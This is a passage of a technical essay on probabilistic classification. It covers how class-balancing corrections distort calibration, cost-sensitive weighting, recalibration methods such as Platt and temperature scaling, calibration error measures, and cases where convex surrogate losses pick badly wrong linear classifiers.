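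Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three methods on logistic regression. They simulated 24 scenarios 2,000 times each, with training sets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 1, 10 or 30 per cent. Their main measure was the calibration intercept, the constant that must be added to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. Without balancing, the median intercept was between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing, it was at most −4.5 for 1 per cent events, −2.1 for 10 per cent and −0.7 for 30 per cent, where the formula gives −4.60, −2.20 and −0.85. Re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed the bias, except in one scenario where undersampling left about 50 patients for 24 predictors.

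Balancing the classes did not help the models to rank patients, and lowering the decision threshold achieved a similar effect on decisions more simply. In data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of which were malignant, the model trained without balancing detected 31 per cent of the cancers in the test set at a threshold of 0.5. Balancing the classes, or instead lowering the threshold to 0.192, the cancer rate in the training data, raised this to between 69 and 75 per cent but reduced the share of benign tumours classified correctly from 96 per cent to between 74 and 78 per cent.

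Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Tipping the Balance*, using eight types of model on ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients. The table compares some of their calibration intercepts with the formula's predictions.

| Data set and model | Positives | Predicted | Under-sampling | Over-sampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in Pima women, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
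| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Survival of sepsis, gradient boosting | 92.6% | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| 48-hour mortality, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

The first three rows match closely. The sign is positive for sepsis because survival is the common outcome, so balancing makes the model underestimate the probability of survival. In the last two rows, the formula still works for undersampling but fails for SMOTE, and in one of them it also fails for oversampling. A likely reason is that boosted trees can fit the repeated or synthetic cases closely without raising new patients' scores much. Resampling doesn't explain every intercept in the study, since a model of cardiovascular death had an intercept of −3.30 even when trained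 on the original data.

Across all models, balancing lowered the median probability of ranking a random positive above a random negative by 0.002 to 0.01. This small drop fits the theory, since adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080.

SMOTE is harder to correct for than random sampling because it changes p₊ as well as π. In tests of tree ensembles on five public data sets, Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that subtracting the shift corrected the predicted probabilities after undersampling but not after SMOTE. However, SMOTE added only 0.009 to the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Undersampling raised that gap from 0.008 to 0.395 on a data set with 70 negatives per positive. Liu attributes this increase largely to the small training sets that undersampling leaves, but much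 of it probably came from the shift itself, since subtracting the shift worked.

The studies disagree about whether recalibration, which refits the map from scores to probabilities on separate data, removes the damage. Liu found that it did, but Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) found in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* that it sometimes did not. They combined four imbalance corrections with six learning algorithms in 18 simulated scenarios, and in every scenario the uncorrected models were calibrated at least as well as the corrected ones.

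Much of the research on SMOTE could not have detected this problem. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) examined 71 empirical studies and found none that reported a measure of calibration. They also describe a benchmark of 104 data sets in which SMOTE improved the average ranking performance of single decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, but most of the independent comparisons they review found little or no gain with stronger learners, such as boosted trees.

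### When unequal weights are right

The best argument for reweighting is that some mistakes are worse than others. Scott gives a missed positive a cost of 1 − α and a false alarm a cost of α, so predicting positive is best exactly when η exceeds α. If a lender loses nine times as much from a default as from wrongly refusing a loan, α is 0.1. Weighting defaulters ninefold raises a default probability of 0.1 to 0.5, so the sign of the score gives the decision with the lowest expected cost. Scott proves that a loss is consistent for classification if and only if its weighted version is consistent for the cost-sensitive problem.

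With the logistic loss and an unrestricted model, the lender could instead leave the weights unchanged and reject applicants whose estimated probability exceeds 0.1. A support vector machine doesn't estimate this probability, so a lender using one has to build the costs into training.

Babii, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, extend the argument to costs that vary with the case. Suppose a loan loses L if the borrower defaults and earns Π if the borrower repays, where both depend on x. Weighting defaults by L and repayments by Π gives a best score of

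ln(η/(1 − η)) + ln(L/Π),

which is positive exactly when refusing the loan is better. A loan that could lose 4,000 or earn 1,000 is worth making up to a default probability of 0.2. Their guarantees cover logistic regression, boosting and deep networks, provided that wrong decisions cost more than right ones and η stays away from 0 and 1.

This defence does not justify routinely balancing the classes. Scott, following Steinwart, warns that weights that work well on unbalanced data may not match the costs. Balancing the lender's data puts the threshold at the overall default rate of 0.225, as if a missed default cost 3.4 times as much as a refused good loan, whatever the real costs are. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues add that the right threshold can differ between hospitals and patients. Each user can apply their own costs to a calibrated probability, but a weighted score has one set of costs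 built in until someone subtracts the shift.

### When the population changes after training

A model can also become wrong because the population changes. If the lender's overall default rate rises from 0.225 to 0.4, the right response depends on why it rose.

If defaulters and repayers each still resemble those in the past data, p₊ and p₋ are unchanged and only π has changed. Every log-odds then rises by ln(0.4/0.6) − ln(0.225/0.775) ≈ 0.83, and the lender can add this constant to the old scores. The default probabilities of the three groups rise from 0.05, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.11, 0.36 and 0.84.

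The overall default rate can also rise because riskier people start applying, for example if the riskiest group grows from 20 to about 47 per cent of applicants at the expense of the safest. Applicants with a given x default as often as before, so η(x) and the best scores stay the same, and adding 0.83 to the scores would make correct probabilities wrong.

A recession might instead raise η(x) more for the self-employed than for civil servants. No single constant can then correct the scores, so the lender needs to retrain the model on recent loans with known outcomes.

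The overall default rate is the same in all three cases, so the lender has to compare each group's recent default rate with its old one. If these rates have not changed, the old scores are still right. If their log-odds have all risen by about the same amount, adding that amount to the old scores is enough, but if the rises are unequal, the lender has to retrain the model.

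## When probabilities from a proper loss are calibrated

Comparing predicted with observed default rates is also the usual way to judge a model when the population has not changed. A model is calibrated if the two rates match at every probability it predicts. This is weaker than recovering η(x), because it concerns only the average over everyone with the same prediction. Minimising a strictly proper loss over all functions gives η(x), and therefore calibration, but minimising it over a restricted model class can give neither.

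### Calibration without recovery

The lender's overall default rate is 0.225. A model that gives every applicant this probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe applicants from risky ones. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use such a predictor to show that calibration can't be the only goal.

Gopalan and Hu prove that people who see only a calibrated prediction can do no better than to act as if it were the true probability, whatever their costs. Only calibrated models give this guarantee for every decision. If a lender with a 10 per cent limit sees only a prediction of 0.225 for every applicant, it should reject them all. Accepting the safest half would be better, but the lender can't identify them from the prediction.

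An even weaker property is that predictions are correct on average over the whole population. *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees* (2026) states that recovering η(x) implies calibration, which implies a correct overall average. For an insurer, calibration means that customers who pay a given price cover their own claims on average, while a correct overall average alone allows one price group to subsidise another.

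### How the loss splits

Let q be the model's probability for an applicant, and let c be the fraction of defaults among all applicants who receive the same q. The excess log loss at an input is KL(η‖q), as shown earlier. Subtracting the excess that c would have had gives

KL(η‖q) − KL(η‖c) = η ln(c/q) + (1 − η) ln((1 − c)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is linear in η, and η averages c among the applicants who receive q. Averaging over them therefore replaces η with c, and the result is KL(c‖q). Writing E for the average over the population,

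average log loss = E[KL(c‖q)] + E[KL(η‖c)] + E[H(η)].

The first term is the calibration error, measured in units of log loss. The second, the grouping term, is the loss added by giving the same probability to applicants whose class probabilities differ. The third is the entropy that no model can remove. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same split for every proper loss. Under the squared loss, for example, the grouping term is the average variance of η among applicants with the same prediction. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) credits DeGroot and Fienberg with an earlier general version in 1983. Many papers combine the last two terms under the name "refinement".

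Suppose a model's only input is whether an applicant belongs to the lender's riskiest fifth. It assigns those applicants a default probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.05, but the true default rates are 0.7 and 0.106.

| Model | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for everyone | 0 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Two groups, 0.05 and 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
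| Two groups, 0.106 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| True class probabilities | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The overconfident model in the second row has a lower loss than the calibrated base rate because its grouping loss is smaller. Minimizing the loss over these two models would therefore select the uncalibrated one.

### A logistic regression that is not calibrated

This choice can arise in logistic regression. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single input x and two equally common classes. Negative cases are spread evenly over [−3, 1] and positive cases over [−1, 3]. The true probability of the positive class is therefore 0 below −1, 1/2 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1.

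The classes are mirror images, so the best intercept is 0 and the model's probability is σ(wx) for some slope w. Let z be the label coded as 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives E[x(σ(wx) − z)] = 0. The density of x is 1/4 in the overlap and 1/8 on either side, so the condition becomes

2∫₀¹ x(σ(wx) − ½) dx = ∫₁³ x(1 − σ(wx)) dx.

As w increases, the left side grows because the steeper curve is more overconfident in the overlap, and the right side shrinks because the curve is less underconfident outside it. The two sides are equal, at about 0.219, when w ≈ 1.45.

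| x | True probability | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Just below 1 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Just above 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.99 |

Here w minimises the loss over the whole population, so the miscalibration is not due to limited data. The model class does contain a calibrated model, the one with a slope of 0, which gives everyone the base rate of 1/2. But its log loss is 0.693, compared with 0.424 at the best slope and 0.347 for the true probabilities. The best slope gives every x a different probability, so the grouping term is zero, and the whole excess of about 0.08 over the loss of the true probabilities is calibration error. The sign of the score still gives the Bayes classifier.

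Logistic regression with an intercept guarantees that the average prediction equals the average outcome on the training data. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the intercept is the average of σ(f) − z, which must be zero at the minimum. The average of σ(f) − z multiplied by any input must also be zero. If that input is 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for others, the average prediction for the self-employed matches their default rate. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) points this out for categories in general.

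Actuaries call the overall match the balance property, since it makes total premiums equal total claims in the data. Wüthrich (2026) stresses in *The Balance Property* that it depends only on the fitting procedure, so it holds even if the model is wrong. The property generally fails for other links, because the derivative includes an extra factor that varies with the prediction. A penalty on the intercept would also break it.

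In the overlapping-classes example, predictions and outcomes both average 0.5, yet predictions just below 0.81 come true only half the time. The calibration intercept in the resampling studies doesn't detect this kind of error either. An intercept far from zero shows that a model is miscalibrated, but a model can also be miscalibrated when its intercept is zero.

### When no relabelling lowers the loss

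Someone who saw only this logistic regression's probabilities and the outcomes could correct the probabilities. Replacing every probability between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5, every higher one with 1 and every lower one with 0 gives the true probabilities. This correction is a relabelling, which is a function κ that replaces each probability p with κ(p). Błasiok and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper loss, a model is calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers its expected loss.

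Suppose first that the model is calibrated, so a fraction p of the cases that receive probability p are positive. Because the loss is proper, no other stated probability has a lower expected loss on these cases, so replacing p with κ(p) can't lower it. This holds for every p, so applying κ can't lower the expected loss over all cases either.

If a model is not calibrated, replacing each predicted probability p with c(p), the fraction of positives among the cases that receive p, lowers its average loss. The expected loss stays the same where c(p) equals p and falls where they differ, because a strictly proper loss is lowest only at the true fraction. The cases where they differ have positive total probability because the model is not calibrated, so the average loss falls.

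Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that the calibration term in the decomposition equals the loss that the best relabelling removes. Some models can carry out any relabelling of their own outputs. A decision tree, for example, can do so by changing the probabilities at its leaves. If its leaf values minimise a strictly proper loss on a population, the tree is therefore calibrated on that population. A logistic regression with linear scores cannot carry out every relabelling, so minimising the loss does not guarantee that it is calibrated.

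A neural network can't be expected to compute every relabelling either, since some jump wildly between nearly equal outputs. Błasiok and colleagues therefore ask what follows if only gradual adjustments fail to lower the loss. Their measure is the smooth calibration error, which earlier authors had introduced:

smCE = max over h of E[(z − q)h(q)].

Here h can be any function with values between −1 and 1 that changes by no more than its argument does. The error is large if outcomes are consistently above or below the predictions over some range of q, and it is zero only if the model is calibrated.

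Under the squared loss, the link to relabelling takes two lines. Let β be the average of (z − q)h(q) for some allowed h, and move each prediction from q to q + βh(q). The new loss is

E[(z − q)²] − 2β² + β²E[h(q)²] ≤ E[(z − q)²] − β².

Clipping the new predictions to between 0 and 1 cannot increase the squared loss. So if the smooth calibration error is β, some gradual adjustment of the predictions lowers the squared loss by at least β².

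For the log loss, the adjustments apply to scores. Let G be the largest reduction in loss from replacing f with f + u(f), where u changes by no more than f does and stays between −4 and 4. Let S be the counterpart of smCE in which h is a function of the score and changes by at most 1/4 per unit of score. Then

2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S, and smCE ≤ S.

If no gradual adjustment lowers the log loss by more than 0.0002, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01. Conversely, if the smooth calibration error is small, no gradual adjustment can lower the loss by much.

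The logistic regression fails this test. Its loss falls from 0.424 to 0.383 if we set scores between −0.94 and 0.94 to zero and let the new score rise twice as fast as the old one outside that range. Yet the smooth calibration error S is only about 0.018, while the average gap between the model's probabilities and the true ones is 0.118. The probabilities just below 0.81 are too high and those just above are too low. Because h changes gradually, it gives them similar weights, and their errors mostly cancel. The smooth calibration error can therefore be small even when a model has serious local errors.

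### Why large networks might meet the condition

Many recent networks are well calibrated without any correction, although their outputs are probably far from η(x). Błasiok and colleagues suggest three reasons for this, all still conjectures about how people and algorithms train networks.

One argument is that a few extra layers can compute a gradual adjustment of the score, since it is a function of a single number. If such layers would noticeably lower the loss on new data, the developers of a leading model would probably have added them already. Another argument is that if gradient descent can easily change the weights so that the network applies the adjustment, it should have done so before training finished.

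The remaining reason comes with a small theorem. Suppose training minimises the squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, over a class of models that can apply any gradual adjustment to their own outputs. Suppose also that each adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. Then no adjustment to the trained model can lower the squared loss by more than λ, because the adjusted model would otherwise have a lower penalised loss. The smooth calibration error is therefore at most √λ. Ordinary training may behave like this penalised minimisation, but that remains a hypothesis.

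All three arguments require a low loss on new data, and a network can fit a small training set without achieving this. Błasiok and colleagues use the difference between training loss and loss on new data to explain why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated.

*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives firmer support to the argument about extra layers. Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within many groups as well as overall. Here, the groups are all the sufficiently large ones that a network with k nodes can pick out. The paper shows that minimising the squared loss over networks with n nodes gives a multicalibration error of at most √α for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n.

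If the error were larger, a network with k + 2 more nodes could lower the loss by more than α. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so such an improvement is possible at only a limited number of sizes. With k = 98 and α = 0.01, the error is at most 0.1 for all but 10,000 network sizes. The theorem holds even if none of the networks can represent η(x), but it assumes that training finds the lowest loss for the given size. It does not establish whether gradient descent does so.

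### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

If training leaves a calibration error, the lender can look for a better relabelling directly, using past loans held out from training. Searching over all functions would overfit, so recalibration methods search a small family:

- Platt scaling replaces σ(f) with σ(a + bf) and chooses a and b.
- Temperature scaling uses σ(f/T) and chooses only T. A value above 1 moves every probability towards 1/2.
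- Isotonic regression chooses any non-decreasing step function of the output.

The first two usually minimise the same log loss as training did, but they adjust only one or two numbers instead of all the model's weights. They add no information, and as long as b is positive, they lose none and keep the applicants in the same order. As Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note, recalibration can reduce only the calibration term, so reducing the grouping term requires a different score.

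Temperature scaling, which divides every score by a single number T, can sometimes remove the whole calibration error. Suppose defaulters and repayers are equally common, and their scores are normal with means 2 and −2 and the same variance, 8. The log ratio of the two densities at a score f is f/2, so the correct probability of default is σ(f/2), which is temperature scaling with T = 2. Berta and colleagues prove that temperature scaling is enough for linear models with normally distributed inputs of this symmetric kind. If one class is more common, the correction also needs a constant, which Platt scaling provides.

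The logistic regression with overlapping classes is at the other extreme. Platt scaling turns σ(wx) into σ(a + bwx), which is another logistic regression on x. Training has already found the best such model, so Platt and temperature scaling both leave it unchanged on the same population. Isotonic regression can represent the correct steps from 0 to 0.5 to 1, but its flexibility increases variance when the held-out set is small, as *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) notes.

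Temperature scaling also works badly for models trained with class weights. The ninefold weight from the earlier example moves a default probability of 0.1 to a score of 0, which stays 0 when divided by T. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not correct class-weighted tree ensembles on a benchmark for predicting which telephone customers will leave. The ensembles' probabilities clustered in two peaks. Isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five models, and Platt scaling halved the calibration error of the two worst.

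That is a single data set. Across nearly 2,000 experiments, *CalArena* (2026) found that parametric methods based on logistic regression consistently did better than the alternatives, including non-parametric ones. A small family with a constant term is therefore a sensible default, and isotonic regression is worth trying when held-out data are plentiful or a plot shows a shape that the family can't fit.

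Recalibration also affects when training should stop. Berta and colleagues found that the calibration and refinement terms of the loss are usually lowest at different points in training, so the point with the lowest total loss is best for neither. They recommend choosing the point with the lowest held-out loss after temperature scaling, then keeping the rescaled model. On most of 65 tabular data sets with at least 10,000 examples, this gave a lower test loss than choosing the point with the lowest raw loss and rescaling afterwards.

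### Measuring calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, the population average of |c(q) − q|. For the logistic regression above, it is 0.118. On real data, c(q) is unknown, and few cases share the same prediction. To estimate the ECE, analysts usually sort the cases into bins by predicted probability, take the gap between the average outcome and the average prediction in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin.

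*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two sources of error in this estimate. Chance makes the gaps too large. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 loans a probability of 0.2, the average gap in that bin is still about 0.03. Binning makes the gaps too small when errors of opposite sign share a bin. Even on unlimited data, the ECE of the logistic regression appears to be 0.049 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0 with a single bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that, for a squared version of the measure, binning never overstates the population error.

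The estimate also depends on the number of bins. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 bins changed it by about 13 per cent for confidence ratings from the language model GPT-5.2.

Even without sampling error, a tiny change in a model's predictions can change the ECE sharply. Gopalan and Hu consider two equally common kinds of case, one always positive and one always negative. A model that gives both a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of 0. Raising the first to 0.501 and lowering the second to 0.499 moves both predictions slightly closer to the outcomes, but the ECE becomes 0.499. The smooth calibration error barely changes, and one can estimate it efficiently from predictions and outcomes.

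Stability has a drawback for people who act on the predictions. If the example is reversed, so that the cases that are always positive get 0.499 and the others get 0.501, the smooth calibration error is below 0.001, but a user who decides at 0.5 is wrong every time. Swapping the two decisions would make them all right. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows that such cases exist however small the smooth calibration error is. Adding a little random noise to the predictions before deciding partly fixes the problem. The ECE gives a direct guarantee: with payoffs between 0 and 1, a user who trusts the predictions loses at most twice the ECE. But estimating the ECE can take far more data than estimating the smooth calibration error.

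The relabelling theorem suggests another way to estimate calibration error, by fitting a relabelling on some of the data and measuring how much it helps on the rest. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the ECE. For each held-out case, the method records z − q if the fitted relabelling raises the prediction q, and q − z if it lowers q. When the direction is right, the expected value is |c(q) − q|. A wrong direction can only reduce the average, so the expected estimate is never above the true error.

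They tested the method on predictions from 176 real two-class models, with simulated outcomes so that the true error was known. Most estimators that fitted and evaluated a correction on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for the held-out versions. The default version typically recovered 84 per cent of the true ECE, but its accuracy was statistically tied with that of ordinary binning with equal numbers of cases in each bin. Its main advantage with two classes is that a high estimate is good evidence of miscalibration, though a low one may only mean that the method failed to detect it.

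Calibration measures can also reward dishonest forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecaster who predicts fair coin flips, followed by events whose outcomes are certain. Suppose 55 of 100 flips come up heads. Honest forecasts of 0.5 then differ from the observed frequency by 0.05. If the forecaster also states 0.5 for ten later events that certainly won't happen, 55 of the 110 events forecast at 0.5 occur, and the ECE falls to 0.

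They prove that no measure for forecasts made in sequence can remove this incentive completely while still separating calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. But ignoring errors of the size that chance produces and adding a little squared loss can make the incentive extremely small. When all predictions come before any outcome is known, a measure can remove the incentive completely, and *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives one.

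A strictly proper loss avoids the problem, because stating 0.5 for an event that certainly won't happen raises the expected loss regardless of what happened before. *CalArena* therefore ranks recalibration methods by how much they lower proper losses on test data. This ranking also penalizes methods for discarding information, so a method that replaced every prediction with the base rate would score badly despite being perfectly calibrated.

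## When the model class does not contain the log-odds

If the model class does not contain the log-odds, a model can predict the wrong class as well as the wrong probability. In the previous section, a logistic regression on two overlapping classes was miscalibrated, but its score still had the right sign everywhere because the example was symmetric. In general, a linear model's scores can't be set separately at each input, so the line with the lowest logistic risk can have the wrong sign at most inputs, even when another line has the right sign at nearly all of them.

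### A best line that points the wrong way

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, prove this with a single input x. One version of their population is:

| x | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 5% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 45% |
| 0.1 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | −1 | 5% |

The model's score is f(x) = wx + b. With b = 0 and a positive slope w, the model predicts the positive class to the right of zero. It misclassifies only the 10 per cent of cases at −1 and 1, and no other line has a lower error rate.

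Changing the sign of both x and the label leaves the population the same, so the best intercept is 0. The logistic risk is then

0.1 ln(1 + e^w) + 0.9 ln(1 + e^(−0.1w)),

and its slope at w = 0 is

0.1 × ½ − 0.9 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.005.

The risk is convex and increasing at zero, so its minimum is at a negative w, about −0.18. The best line under the logistic loss is therefore reversed, so it predicts the negative class to the right of zero and misclassifies 90 per cent of cases.

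There are nine times as many cases near zero as at −1 and 1, but a change in w moves the scores of the cases near zero only a tenth as much. The reversed line has an average loss of 0.6927, barely below the 0.6931 from scoring every case 0. A slope of 1 or 10 misclassifies only 10 per cent of cases, but the average loss is higher, at 0.711 for a slope of 1 and 1.28 for a slope of 10.

More generally, let a fraction ν of the cases lie at −1 and 1 with labels as above, and let the rest lie at −M and M. The best line is reversed whenever ν exceeds M/(1 + M), which is 0.091 for M = 0.1. The calculation uses only the slope of the loss at a margin of 0, so the result holds for every convex loss that is consistent for classification. By choosing M small enough, we can make ν as small as we like and bring the error rate of the reversed line, 1 − ν, as close to 1 as we like.

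An unrestricted score makes no errors here, because x determines the label. Adding x³ as a second input is enough to achieve this, since the score x − 2x³ has the right sign at all four points. Training on this larger class can bring the logistic risk arbitrarily close to zero. Once the risk is below 0.034, the model classifies all four points correctly, because a mistake at even the rarest one adds at least 0.05 × ln 2 to the risk.

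The example is consistent with Zhang's bound, which compares a model's surrogate risk with the lowest possible over all functions. Here that minimum is 0, so the reversed line has an excess surrogate risk of 0.693, which is large enough that the bound allows any error rate.

### Guarantees based on margins

Ben-David and colleagues next ask what a surrogate can guarantee if some line classifies most cases correctly by a clear margin. Suppose the line's scores lie between −B and B, and all but a fraction ν of the cases have a margin of at least 1. If inputs have length at most 1, a larger B allows the well-classified cases to lie closer to the boundary, as close as about 1/B.

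The hinge loss is 0 on the well-classified cases and at most B + 1 on the others, so this line has an average hinge loss of at most (B + 1)ν. The line that minimises the hinge loss can't have a higher average. Every mistake has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the minimiser's error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. In the reversed-line example, B is 10 and ν is 0.1, so the bound is 1.1, which is too large to be useful. If ν were 0.01, the error rate would be at most 0.11.

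No convex loss can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor of two. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every convex loss, the worst-case error rate of the minimiser is at least (B + 1)ν/2, or 1/2 if that is smaller. A population like the one in their proof shows why:

| x | Label | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 1% |
| −0.1 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | +1 | 94% |

The line f(x) = 10x misclassifies only the 1 per cent of cases at x = −1, but each of those has a hinge loss of 11, so the average hinge loss is 0.11. A constant score of 1 has an average hinge loss of 0.10, the lowest of any line, but misclassifies 5 per cent of cases. The line that minimises the average logistic loss is about 4.3x + 2.8, which misclassifies the cases at both x = −1 and x = −0.1, or 6 per cent in total.

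For other losses, the guarantee depends on how steeply the loss rises for badly wrong scores. The worst-case error rate grows at least like B²ν for the squared and modified squared losses, and at least like e^B ν for the exponential loss, until it reaches a constant. For the logistic loss, the lower bound grows only linearly in B, as for the hinge loss. Multiplying the good line's scores by ln(1/ν) and repeating the hinge argument gives an upper bound of order Bν ln(1/ν), so the logistic loss is at most a logarithmic factor worse than the hinge loss by this measure.

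If some line classifies every case correctly, then ν is 0, and minimizing any convex loss that is consistent for classification gives a line without errors.

### Restricting decisions but not scores

The hinge loss has a further advantage when a rule limits the lender's decisions but not its scores. Suppose a regulator requires a lender who rejects one applicant to reject everyone with a lower income. Thirty per cent of applicants have low incomes and a default probability of 0.4. Another 5 per cent have middle incomes and a default probability of 0.95. The rest have higher incomes and are safe. The Bayes classifier would reject only the middle-income group, which the regulator forbids.

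The lender can accept everyone, which raises the error rate above the Bayes error by 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, or reject both groups, which raises it by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so accepting everyone is better. If the lender can choose any scores whose signs obey the rule, the best score for a group it must misclassify is 0, or just on the wrong side of 0. Under the hinge loss, the excess risk of such a score equals the excess error, so minimizing the hinge loss also leads to accepting everyone. Under the logistic loss, the excess risks are about 0.025 for accepting everyone and 0.006 for rejecting both groups, so minimizing it leads to rejecting both groups, which is the worse rule.

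Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, prove that the hinge loss is, up to a constant factor, the only surrogate that always finds the best permitted rule in this setting. Even the hinge loss can fail when the form of the score is also restricted, as the reversed line shows. Some restrictions are harmless, though. When the rule must be monotone, minimising the hinge loss over monotone scores between −1 and 1 still finds the best monotone rule, and this is a linear programming problem.

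### Populations without extreme cases

In the reversed-line example, a few cases move the line far more than the others do. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) study how badly logistic regression can do on better-behaved populations. They consider linear scores without an intercept and write OPT for the lowest error rate that any such score achieves. They assume the inputs are spread out in every direction, without sharp concentrations or many distant points. Frei and colleagues had already shown that, under similar conditions, training with the logistic loss brings the error rate down to order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, and Ji and colleagues prove that it can't do better in general.

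Their counterexample has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and the label is the sign of x₁ except in a fraction OPT of cases. These wrongly labelled cases fill two small squares, around (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). More than half of all cases are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. Others lie in two strips of width √OPT along the correct boundary, the vertical axis. One strip is just to the right of the axis's upper half, and the other is just to the left of its lower half.

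Large weights would give the wrongly labelled cases a very large loss, so a minimiser pointing in nearly the right direction has weights of order at most 1/√OPT. Cases in the strips then have scores of order 1, so their loss is still noticeable even when they are classified correctly. Giving some weight to x₂ moves the boundary away from the strips and lowers this loss. The minimiser therefore tilts by an angle of order √OPT or more and misclassifies a share of the disc of the same order.

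The theorem shows that the minimiser's error rate is at least √OPT/(60π) whenever OPT is at most 0.01. This bound exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.00003, because the constant is so small. The result therefore matters for how the error scales as OPT shrinks, but it doesn't show that logistic regression does badly at ordinary error rates.

The tilt occurs because the logistic loss penalises correct predictions near the boundary, and so favours boundaries with few cases nearby. Ji and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, in every two-dimensional projection of the inputs, the density changes gradually with the angle. A small tilt then hardly changes the number of cases near the boundary. The strips violate this smoothness condition because they have sharp edges. Under the condition, the logistic minimiser's error rate is at most a constant times OPT if the inputs are bounded.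 If the inputs are unbounded but distant points are rare, the bound also includes logarithmic factors.

Without the smoothness condition, a second stage of training gives nearly the same guarantee. Logistic regression first finds a direction within an angle of order √OPT of the best one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent then continues from there with the loss max(−v, 0), a hinge loss with its kink at a margin of 0. This loss does not penalise correct predictions, so the number of cases near the boundary no longer matters. Setting every weight to zero would also give a loss of 0, so the second stage only allows weight vectors whose component along the first-stage direction is at least 1. For bounded inputs, the best model found during the first 1/ε² or so steps has an expected error rate of order OPT + ε. This method needs two stages, whereas earlier methods with such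 guarantees had to solve about log(1/OPT) minimisation problems.

### Random label noise

Ben-David and Ji place the wrong labels where they do most damage. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, show that linear models can also fail when every label has the same chance of being wrong. Their data consist of four examples with two inputs, all of them positive:

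- one at (1, 0);
- two at (γ, −γ);
- one at (γ, 5γ).

Here γ is a small positive number, and the score x₁ classifies all four examples correctly. Suppose each label is then flipped with probability ρ. For any ρ between 0 and 1/2 and any loss in a broad convex family that includes the logistic and exponential losses, there is a γ for which the best linear score misclassifies both examples at (γ, −γ). Its error rate on the clean data is then 1/2.

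Suppose ρ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02. After the flips, each example is positive with probability 0.9, so the best unrestricted score under the logistic loss is ln 9, or about 2.20, at every point. A linear score that used only x₁ would need a weight of 110 to reach 2.20 at the three examples near the origin. But the score at (1, 0) would then be 110, and the loss there would be about 110 whenever the label is flipped.

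Minimising the risk instead gives weights of about 2.5 on x₁ and 9.3 on x₂. Increasing the weight on x₂ raises the score at (0.02, 0.1) five times as fast as it lowers the score at (0.02, −0.02). The lower loss at the first point outweighs the higher loss on the two examples at the second, which are misclassified with a score of −0.14 each.

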